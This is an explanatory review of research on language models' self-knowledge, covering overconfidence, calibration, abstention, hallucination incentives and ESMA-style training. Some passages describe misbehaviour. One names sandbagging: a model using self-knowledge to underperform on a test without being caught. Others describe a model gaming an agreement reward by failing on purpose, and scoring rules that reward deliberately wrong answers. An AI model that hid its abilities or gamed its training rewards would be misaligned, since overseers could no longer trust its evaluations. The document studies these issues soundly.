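In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) described 1,140 short programming tasks to a range of Llama, GPT and Claude models and asked each model how likely it was to solve each one. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at predicting this, except within the Claude family.

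The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a working program and losing $1 for a faulty one. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

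Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve, as its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions given their inflated estimates. Each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent level of confidence and declined those below it. The thresholds also implied that the models were averse to risk. For example, if a model with no profit so far accepts only above 70%, it is weighting a lost dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as a gained one ($c \approx 2.3$).

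The model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen "YES" or "NO" to fit the number it had just written. This weakens the result as evidence about how models decide. The model also needed little knowledge of its own particular abilities to decide on the contracts. To get an even mix, the researchers used tasks that all the models they had tested at that stage could solve and tasks that none of them could. A good sense of what is hard for models in general would therefore have been enough.

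In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix faults in real software, using up to 70 commands per task, and estimated their chances of success after each command. As they worked, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve and later rose slowly on the ones they went on to fail, so their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than the others'.

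These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared three open models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest open models, while Qwen3.5-9B and its derivative Tmax-9B are small enough to run on a personal device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The predicted success rates below are the true rates plus the published gaps.

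| Benchmark and model | True success | Predicted success (derived) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 86% | 13 |
| TBLite, Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 77% | 22 |
| TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 77% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 56% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 63% | 41 |

On both benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B predicted a higher success rate for itself than Tmax-9B did, but succeeded less often. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

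Even GLM-5.2's estimates had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, worse than the 0.20 or lower it would have scored by stating its average success rate for every task. This may be mostly because its estimates were too high overall, which is easy to correct using past results. Suvarna and colleagues' main figures do not include an AUROC, so they don't show how well the models' estimates separated the tasks they would fail from those they would complete.

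Better self-knowledge would make models safer in some ways but more dangerous in others. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model used in a cyberattack would be more dangerous if it could avoid actions that were likely to fail and reveal the attack. To hide its abilities by aiming for a particular low score on a test, a model would also need to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would get too many questions wrong and miss its target, which might reveal that it was underperforming on purpose.

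### Confidence and opting out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined what makes a model decline. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the option it chose, adjusted to improve calibration. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its refusals in the second much better than did the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. By the rule above, it behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3.3 times the reward for a right one.

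However, the switch from declining to answering was very gradual. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same as in the first round, it kept 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, so its refusals barely distinguished between the two. Its confidence distinguished between them much better. The reported AUROC of 0.90 implies that about 94% of its answers would have been right if it had declined the same number of questions but answered the ones on which it was most confident.

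Given its results, GPT-4o's policy would score higher than both answering everything and declining everything only if the penalty for a mistake were between about 1.5 and 2.2 points.

The prompt may partly explain this. It said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the model to choose the fifth option if it found no clearly correct answer. Some refusals may therefore have meant "none of these is right" rather than "I don't know".

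To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along or against a "high confidence" direction. At the strongest settings, the model declined 7% of questions with added confidence and 66.5% with reduced confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. The changes were small, at most 6% of the size of the activations. But the researchers had found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions where it preferred that answer only slightly. The direction could therefore include a tendency to decline as well as confidence in the answer.

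The confidence that models state in words also helped to predict their refusals, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. This held for all four models tested, although stated confidence predicted which answers were right less well than token probabilities did. Models may therefore base their refusals partly on a less reliable judgment, which would make those refusals less accurate.

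Finally, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer. GPT-4o declined more often as this threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it declined half the time even at 80% confidence. With the same instructions, Gemma almost never declined until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

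### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so $c = 0$ in the rule above. A model that guesses someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none, so guessing is the better choice.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a major reason models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If two models have the same knowledge but one reports when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on most benchmarks, and developers who choose by score will choose the guesser.

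The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an honest refusal could still score lower than a fairly good answer containing a falsehood. They argue that separate tests for hallucination don't solve the problem as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

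They also explain why models produce falsehoods even before anyone grades their answers. A model first learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one cannot work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to invent birthdays for at least 20% of people, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

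Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the same rule in reverse, since answering then raises the expected score only when confidence is above $t$. (They give the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model could then be honest and still get the best possible score at every target. If the target is unstated, the penalty determines whether a model that often declines outscores one that usually answers.

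Ordinary grading certainly rewards guessing, but it is less clear how much this explains models' behavior. The paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Developers also report results on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models differ greatly in how often they decline, so the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. Stating a target may not be enough either, since GPT-4o followed the thresholds in its instructions only loosely.

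### Tests of declining

Researchers have also built tests that reward declining. Yin and colleagues introduced an early one, SelfAware, in 2023. It mixes questions that have answers with questions that don't. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models on AbstentionBench, a 2025 test that combines 20 collections of questions. They found that larger models were hardly better at declining, and that training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average. Reasoning training made models worse at declining even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated.

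*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but don't decline the problems that have none. Su and Cardie found much the same with ambiguous questions.

These tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise a flawed question, which is different from knowing the limits of its own memory. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found separate signals for the two in the activations of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One signal tracked whether the model's answer would be correct, and the other tracked whether the question had an answer at all. Setting a separate threshold for each produced better refusals than a single threshold on overall confidence. For example, a model asked "In which year did Napoleon conquer England?" may know a great deal about Napoleon and be confident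 of a date, but it should not give one because he never conquered England.

Models can also express doubt without declining, by hedging an answer with a word such as "probably". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When models answered questions that left out something essential, they pointed out the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 cases.

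### Wrong answers and declined ones

Some recent evaluations penalise guessing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a score equal to right answers minus wrong answers, with uncertain replies counted as 0. Here $c$ is 1, so the threshold is 50%.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's safety tests, that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If Anthropic calculated the score in the same way, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. Under a higher penalty, Mythos 5.1 would have scored clearly worse than Mythos 5.

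The company Artificial Analysis runs a factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that includes a hallucination rate. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Knowing more facts did not make a model more likely to admit what it didn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 answered more questions correctly than any other model tested but came only 15th on avoiding wrong answers.

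A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random, so a low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge. The rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right. If it answers them all, it gets 50 wrong and declines none, so its rate is 100%. If it declines half at random, it will on average get 25 right and 25 wrong, and its rate will fall to 25/75, or 33%.

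Random refusals probably don't explain the best recent result. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this Google model had the lowest hallucination rate on the November version of the benchmark among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. More than 90% of the answers it gave must have been correct, whether the 4.2% is a share of all the questions or only of those it didn't answer correctly. A model that declined at random would need to be able to answer more than 90% of the whole benchmark correctly to match this. If Gemini 4 Carbon can't, it must have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong.

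## Training models to report what they know

Training could improve a model's self-reports by moving its threshold for saying "Yes", or by making its replies depend on information that previously didn't affect them. Park and colleagues aimed to do more than move the threshold. They trained small open models with Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), which rewards a model for answering correctly and for accurately saying whether it knows the answer.

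### How ESMA works

Most training methods calculate how each parameter affects a model's output on one piece of text, then adjust the parameters accordingly. This is awkward when the goal is for replies in two separate conversations to match. An *evolution strategy* makes random changes to the whole model instead, and favours the changes that work. Each round of ESMA has five steps:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
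2. Put 256 trivia questions to each copy, both as direct questions and as meta questions, in separate conversations.
3. Score each copy on how often it answered correctly and how often its "Yes" or "No" matched the result.
4. Rescale the scores so that the average copy gets 0, better copies get positive scores and worse copies get negative ones.
5. Move the original model's parameters towards the better copies and away from the worse ones.

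The last step follows the formula

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters in round $t$, $\epsilon_i$ is the random change to copy $i$, $\hat{F}_i$ is that copy's rescaled score, $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a parameter happened to go up in the copies that did well and down in those that did badly, it goes up in the next version of the model. Changes that made no difference mostly cancel out. Park and colleagues ran 750 rounds, which comes to 24,000 copies and about 12 million replies.

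### Why the reward includes correct answers

A copy earns one point for a right answer and one point for a self-report that matches the result.

| | Model says "Yes" | Model says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 2 | 1 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on whether a model's answers to meta questions matched its results on the direct questions, the model could get a perfect score by answering every direct question wrongly and saying "No" to every meta question. When Park and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model began to reply "I don't know" to every direct question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. This can happen without anything like a plan, because copies of the model that failed more often had results that were easier to match, so they scored higher and training moved the model toward them. With a smaller step size, accuracy fell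 only from 43% to 36%, while type 2 d-prime, which measures how well "Yes" and "No" separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

Under the combined reward, a model never gains points by failing on purpose. If it can answer a question, it gets 2 points for answering correctly and saying "Yes", but only 1 for answering incorrectly and saying "No". Rewarding correct answers alone raised d-prime only to 0.24.

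The reward also determines how confident a model should be before saying "Yes". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, "Yes" earns $2p$ points on average and "No" always earns 1 point, so "Yes" is the better reply whenever $p$ is above 50%. The prompt reserves "Yes" for answers the model is sure of, but training favors it for any answer that is more likely right than wrong, so a trained model's "Yes" is a weaker claim than the prompt's wording suggests.

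### What improved

| Model | d-prime before | d-prime after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hit rate after (derived) | False alarm rate after (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% | 71% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% | 69% | 33% |
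| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% | 73% | 39% |

The highest score, 1.02, is higher than those of the three commercial models in the same test, although errors in the answer key reduce accurate models' scores more. Before this training, Qwen2.5 3B output "Yes" for 182 of 1,000 questions and got 83 of those right. After training, it output "Yes" for 514 and got 361 of those right.

Some of the improvement came from moving the threshold between "Yes" and "No". The untrained 1.5B model's probabilities for the two words already held enough information for a d-prime of about 0.63, compared with the 0.20 of its actual replies. Training raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.96 if the confidence curves are equally wide. So more than half of this model's gain in d-prime could have come from a better threshold, and the rest from better information. The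 3B model gained more information, as its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.75. The 7B model's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.75, but the model also became much more lenient, saying "Yes" to 47% of the questions it got wrong, up from 24%.

Two 14-billion-parameter models also improved. Qwen1.5 14B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.88. Qwen2.5 14B's score rose only from 0.90 to 0.95, but its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

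The training never used the prompt that lets a model reply "I don't know" instead of answering, but it affected replies to that prompt too. The strict measure that requires all three results to agree rose from 29% to 60% for the 3B model. If its three kinds of reply had been unrelated, the trained model would have reached about 25%. The model had therefore learned more than how to respond to one template. However, it declined about 37% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 51% to 41%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have got more than a quarter of the declined questions right.

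### Answers the model already had

The 3B model's accuracy rose by more than 15 percentage points, which is odd for a method meant to improve self-reports. The training is unlikely to have taught it that many facts, because each copy of the model received only a single score averaged over 256 questions, and not the answers. Its accuracy also rose on question sets it had not trained on, from 34% to 50% on FreebaseQA and from 21% to 37% on WebQuestions.

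The model probably had many of these facts already but failed to produce them in an acceptable form. Before training, it was less accurate than the 1.5B model from the same family, which suggests that something other than missing knowledge lowered its accuracy. It may have responded badly to the instruction to answer "with keywords", or given correct answers in a form that the marking program rejected.

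This complicates the comparison of self-reports before and after training. The untrained model got 643 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the trained model could answer at least 155 of those. The untrained model said "Yes" to 99 of the 643. Some of these "Yes" replies may have been accurate, because the model knew the answer but failed to state it. Its low d-prime would then reflect a problem with its answers as well as its reports.

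Researchers could check this by comparing the untrained model's "Yes" and "No" replies with the trained model's answers. Better answers can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the 1.5B model's d-prime rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly.

### Other questions and other languages

Park and colleagues tested the trained models on other questions without training them further. The 3B model's results were typical.

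| Questions | d-prime before | d-prime after | Raw agreement before | Raw agreement after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA (facts) | 0.27 | 1.17 | 62% | 72% | 50% |
| NQ Open (facts) | 0.34 | 0.84 | 83% | 62% | 23% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 0.19 | 0.60 | 64% | 56% | 37% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 43% | 76% | 80% |

The ability to separate known from unknown facts transferred well to other factual questions, but the threshold for saying "Yes" did not. On NQ Open, the published figures imply that the trained model said "Yes" to nearly half of the questions, although it answered only 23% correctly. The untrained model's reports had matched its results more often because it was usually wrong and usually said "No". Anyone using such a model on questions harder than those it was trained on would need to adjust the threshold.

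After training in English, the 1.5B model's scores also rose in other languages, from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. These gains have little practical use. In Chinese, the trained model got 6% of the questions right but said "Yes" to about 97% of them, judging by its published agreement of 8%.

Transfer to other factual questions doesn't show whether a model's reports draw on what it knows or on the wording of the question. Obscure names suggest a hard question in every collection, and some of the classifiers described earlier reached AUROCs of 0.76 or more on factual questions using only the question's text. All three of the smaller Qwen2.5 models ended up with AUROCs of about 0.75, so they could have learned mainly to recognise questions that look hard.

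### The test with invented facts

To rule out familiarity, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a collection of questions about invented events that could not have appeared in any model's original training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from about 1% to 52%, then applied ESMA using only the ordinary trivia. Neither stage included meta questions about the invented events. The model's d-prime on these events was 0.20 after it learned the facts and 0.65 after ESMA.

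They conclude that the trained model refers to its internal states, because it could not have worked out from what it had learned before which of the invented facts it knew. The other published figures make this doubtful. After ESMA, the model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, so a model that always said "No" when asked whether it knew the answer would have matched its results on the other 48.91%. The reported agreement is 48.97%. Together with a d-prime of 0.65, this implies that the model said "Yes" to fewer than one question in 1,000.

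If these figures are right, the model learned about half of the invented facts and then denied knowing nearly all of them, as a model that relies on familiarity would. It answered most of the few questions that got a "Yes" correctly, which is why d-prime is positive, but so few replies are weak evidence. Before ESMA, the model said "Yes" to roughly half of the questions, and its replies matched its results on 54% of them.

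The test could still favor ESMA, because a model that always answers "No" may give "Yes" a higher probability for facts it knows than for those it doesn't, as the untrained 1.5B model partly did on trivia. The AUROC on the invented facts would show this, but Park and colleagues report only d-prime, agreement and accuracy. Until someone measures the AUROC, the experiment doesn't establish that ESMA gives a model access to its own knowledge.

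### Other ways to train the same skill

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer correctly. Park and colleagues tried a version of this in which the 1.5B model learned to reply "Yes" or "No" to match its own results. They also tried two kinds of reinforcement learning, which samples replies from a model and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. These were Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt.

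| | d-prime, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | d-prime, 3B | Accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.20 | 43% | 0.29 | 36% |
| "Yes" and "No" examples | 0.40 | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| PPO | 0.31 | 43% | 0.38 | 35% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 43% | 0.87 | 35% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 42% | 1.02 | 51% |

Park and colleagues argue that evolution strategies suit this problem because ordinary methods can't calculate gradients across separate conversations. GRPO's results suggest that this is less of an obstacle than they say. GRPO achieved most of ESMA's gain in both models, and the 3B model's self-reports agreed with its results slightly more often after GRPO than after ESMA. GRPO also improved d-prime on all three other factual collections, though less than ESMA did.

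ESMA has practical advantages. Training the 1.5B model with ESMA took just under 4 hours on two processors, compared with over 16 hours with GRPO. Under PPO and GRPO, the model that had learned the invented facts forgot nearly all of them before its self-reports improved.

Park and colleagues also examined which of ESMA's changes mattered. Applying only the largest 10% of the parameter changes to the original 1.5B model raised its d-prime to 0.75, while applying only the smallest 60% had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that a specialised part of the network may handle self-knowledge. But the largest changes would matter most even without such a part. ESMA builds its updates from random numbers that follow a bell curve, and if the total changes do too, the largest 10% account for about 44% of the squared change and the smallest 60% for only 13%. The influential changes were also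 spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, so there is no obvious location for a specialised part.

### Training to decline and training for calibration

Developers more often train models to decline questions or to state accurate probabilities. Park and colleagues tested whether one method of each kind also improved replies to meta questions.

To teach models to decline, they used R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains a model to answer the questions it can answer and decline the rest. They applied it to a version of Qwen2.5 1.5B that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning's inventors used, rose from 15% to 93%. This measure is high when the answers a model is most sure of are the correct ones. But d-prime on the meta questions fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The negative value means that the model was slightly more likely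 to say "Yes" about a question it got wrong than about one it got right.

Like the result on invented facts, this negative score rests on very few replies. The published figures imply that the model said "Yes" to fewer than 1% of the questions. Its accuracy had also fallen from 43% to 21%, perhaps because it now declined many direct questions. R-Tuning probably made the model say "No" to almost everything rather than reversing its sense of what it knows. Even so, a model can learn to report its uncertainty in one format but not in another, which is a problem for anyone who trains and tests with different prompts.

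For calibration, they used a method from Kapoor and colleagues (2024) that trains a model's stated confidence to match how often it is correct.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | d-prime before | d-prime after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.4% | 7.8% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.3% | 2.1% | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
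| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 3.7% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Calibration improved greatly, but the models became only slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. One would expect this if most of the calibration error came from confidence that was too high overall.

The starting errors are surprisingly large. A model that is right 43% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of only 57%. An error of 80% in a model whose confidence is at least somewhat informative must therefore come from a different set of answers or a different way of marking them. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the small changes in AUROC don't depend on it.

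### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Even when training improves a model's predictions of its own accuracy, it may not teach the model to recognise its mistakes. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly before answering them. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers left whole subjects, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data to test the models on unfamiliar topics.

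Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures were measured differently. Yax and colleagues first asked the models for a percentage in words, while after training they read the prediction from a probe attached to the model's last layer. Probes on untrained models can already predict many errors, so part of the improvement may come from reading the activations instead of asking. The researchers did not test a probe on the models without the other training, so we can't tell how much that training contributed. They also gave every model plain text without the usual chat format, which may have made the assistant models' stated percentages worse.

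Their more important finding concerns what the predictions follow. They compared accuracy with *output consistency*, which is how far a model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer, right or wrong. For a question with $M$ options, they define it as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the options. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a consistency of 0, and one that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its chance of picking the correct option is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

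On medical subjects absent from its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It made good predictions for questions it usually got right, but predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, where the held-out sums closely resembled those it had trained on, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

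The other models mostly showed the same pattern. When Yax and colleagues trained models on arithmetic and tested them on medicine or academic subjects, the predictions again followed consistency. The further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the predictions matched consistency rather than accuracy. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and learned their accuracy on particular training questions later.

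Yax and colleagues suggest that the two signals come from different sources. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, but it can learn how accurate it is on a subject only from its results, much as an outside observer would. What it learns about its accuracy in arithmetic doesn't transfer to medicine, because results in one are weak evidence about results in the other.

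The researchers repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network, because the last layer is close to where the model computes its answer and the link to consistency might be only a by-product of the output. The predictions were less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency. Most of the special ability to predict accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

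Following consistency is a reasonable strategy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it strongly favours one option. If it cannot tell which of those answers are wrong, its best prediction is 80% for each of them. To predict an accuracy below chance, it would have to recognise that the option it favours is wrong. Cheang and colleagues found that some mistakes look like correct recall inside a model, which suggests that it often cannot do this.

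For unfamiliar subjects, this kind of training may add little to asking the question and looking at the probabilities the model gives each option. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and models may differ in whether such skills are general or specific to a task. In the models tested here, only the ability to detect uncertainty appears to be general. The experiments covered small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that can work through a problem or look something up has other ways to detect a confident mistake.

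### Rewarding accurate confidence

When developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, they usually give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This rewards guessing for the same reason that ordinary benchmarks do. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that training for the highest average reward can concentrate a model's probability on a single output. If a model's confidence rises with the consistency of its outputs, this training could also make it more confident in its wrong answers.

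*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced an alternative called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and states its confidence $q$ as a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores $-0.64$. Because the penalty is the Brier score, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right gets the highest average score by stating $q = p$. That average is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

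Some scoring rules that reward honest probabilities lack this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, explains that a logarithmic penalty could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose with almost no confidence. Suppose its best answer has a 20% chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, giving that answer and honestly stating 20% earns about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. With the squared penalty, the honest answer earns 0.04 on average, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. Under the logarithmic rule, a deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Park and colleagues ran into the same problem when they rewarded only agreement.

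*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration while RLCR improved it. Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model learns to identify its own mistakes, because an overconfident model can reduce the penalty by always stating its average accuracy. The model that Finlay and colleagues trained to state its confidence before solving mathematics problems did little more than that.

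Other researchers have changed what the stated confidence has to match. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) samples a group of answers to each question and uses the share that are correct as the target for all of them. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 75% for all eight, including the two wrong ones. The target then depends less on the luck of one sample, but it teaches the model how hard the question is for it rather than which of its answers to trust. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. That could help when the doubtful step is visible in the reasoning, but not when the model has confidently recalled a false fact.

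### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to express uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, plays a large part in training its Claude models. It says Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and not sound more or less sure than it is.

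Reporting confidence faithfully and having confidence that is justified are separate requirements. A model that firmly holds a false belief and states it firmly meets only the first. Training a model to be honest about its uncertainty can't fix mistakes it is certain about.

OpenAI (2025) gives more specific instructions in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*. Its models should express uncertainty when this would or should change what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. They should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user asks for them. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

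This ranking differs from ordinary grading because it puts declining above a wrong answer. But it doesn't specify how confident a model must be to answer, since that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. To train a model on the ranking, a developer would have to assign a score to each outcome, and those scores would determine the threshold. The preference for ordinary phrases also makes the model's confidence harder to check, because "I think" could mean 55% or 90%.

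According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its Model Spec in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle false premises. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, calls the Model Spec a "north star" that the company is still bringing its systems closer to. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.
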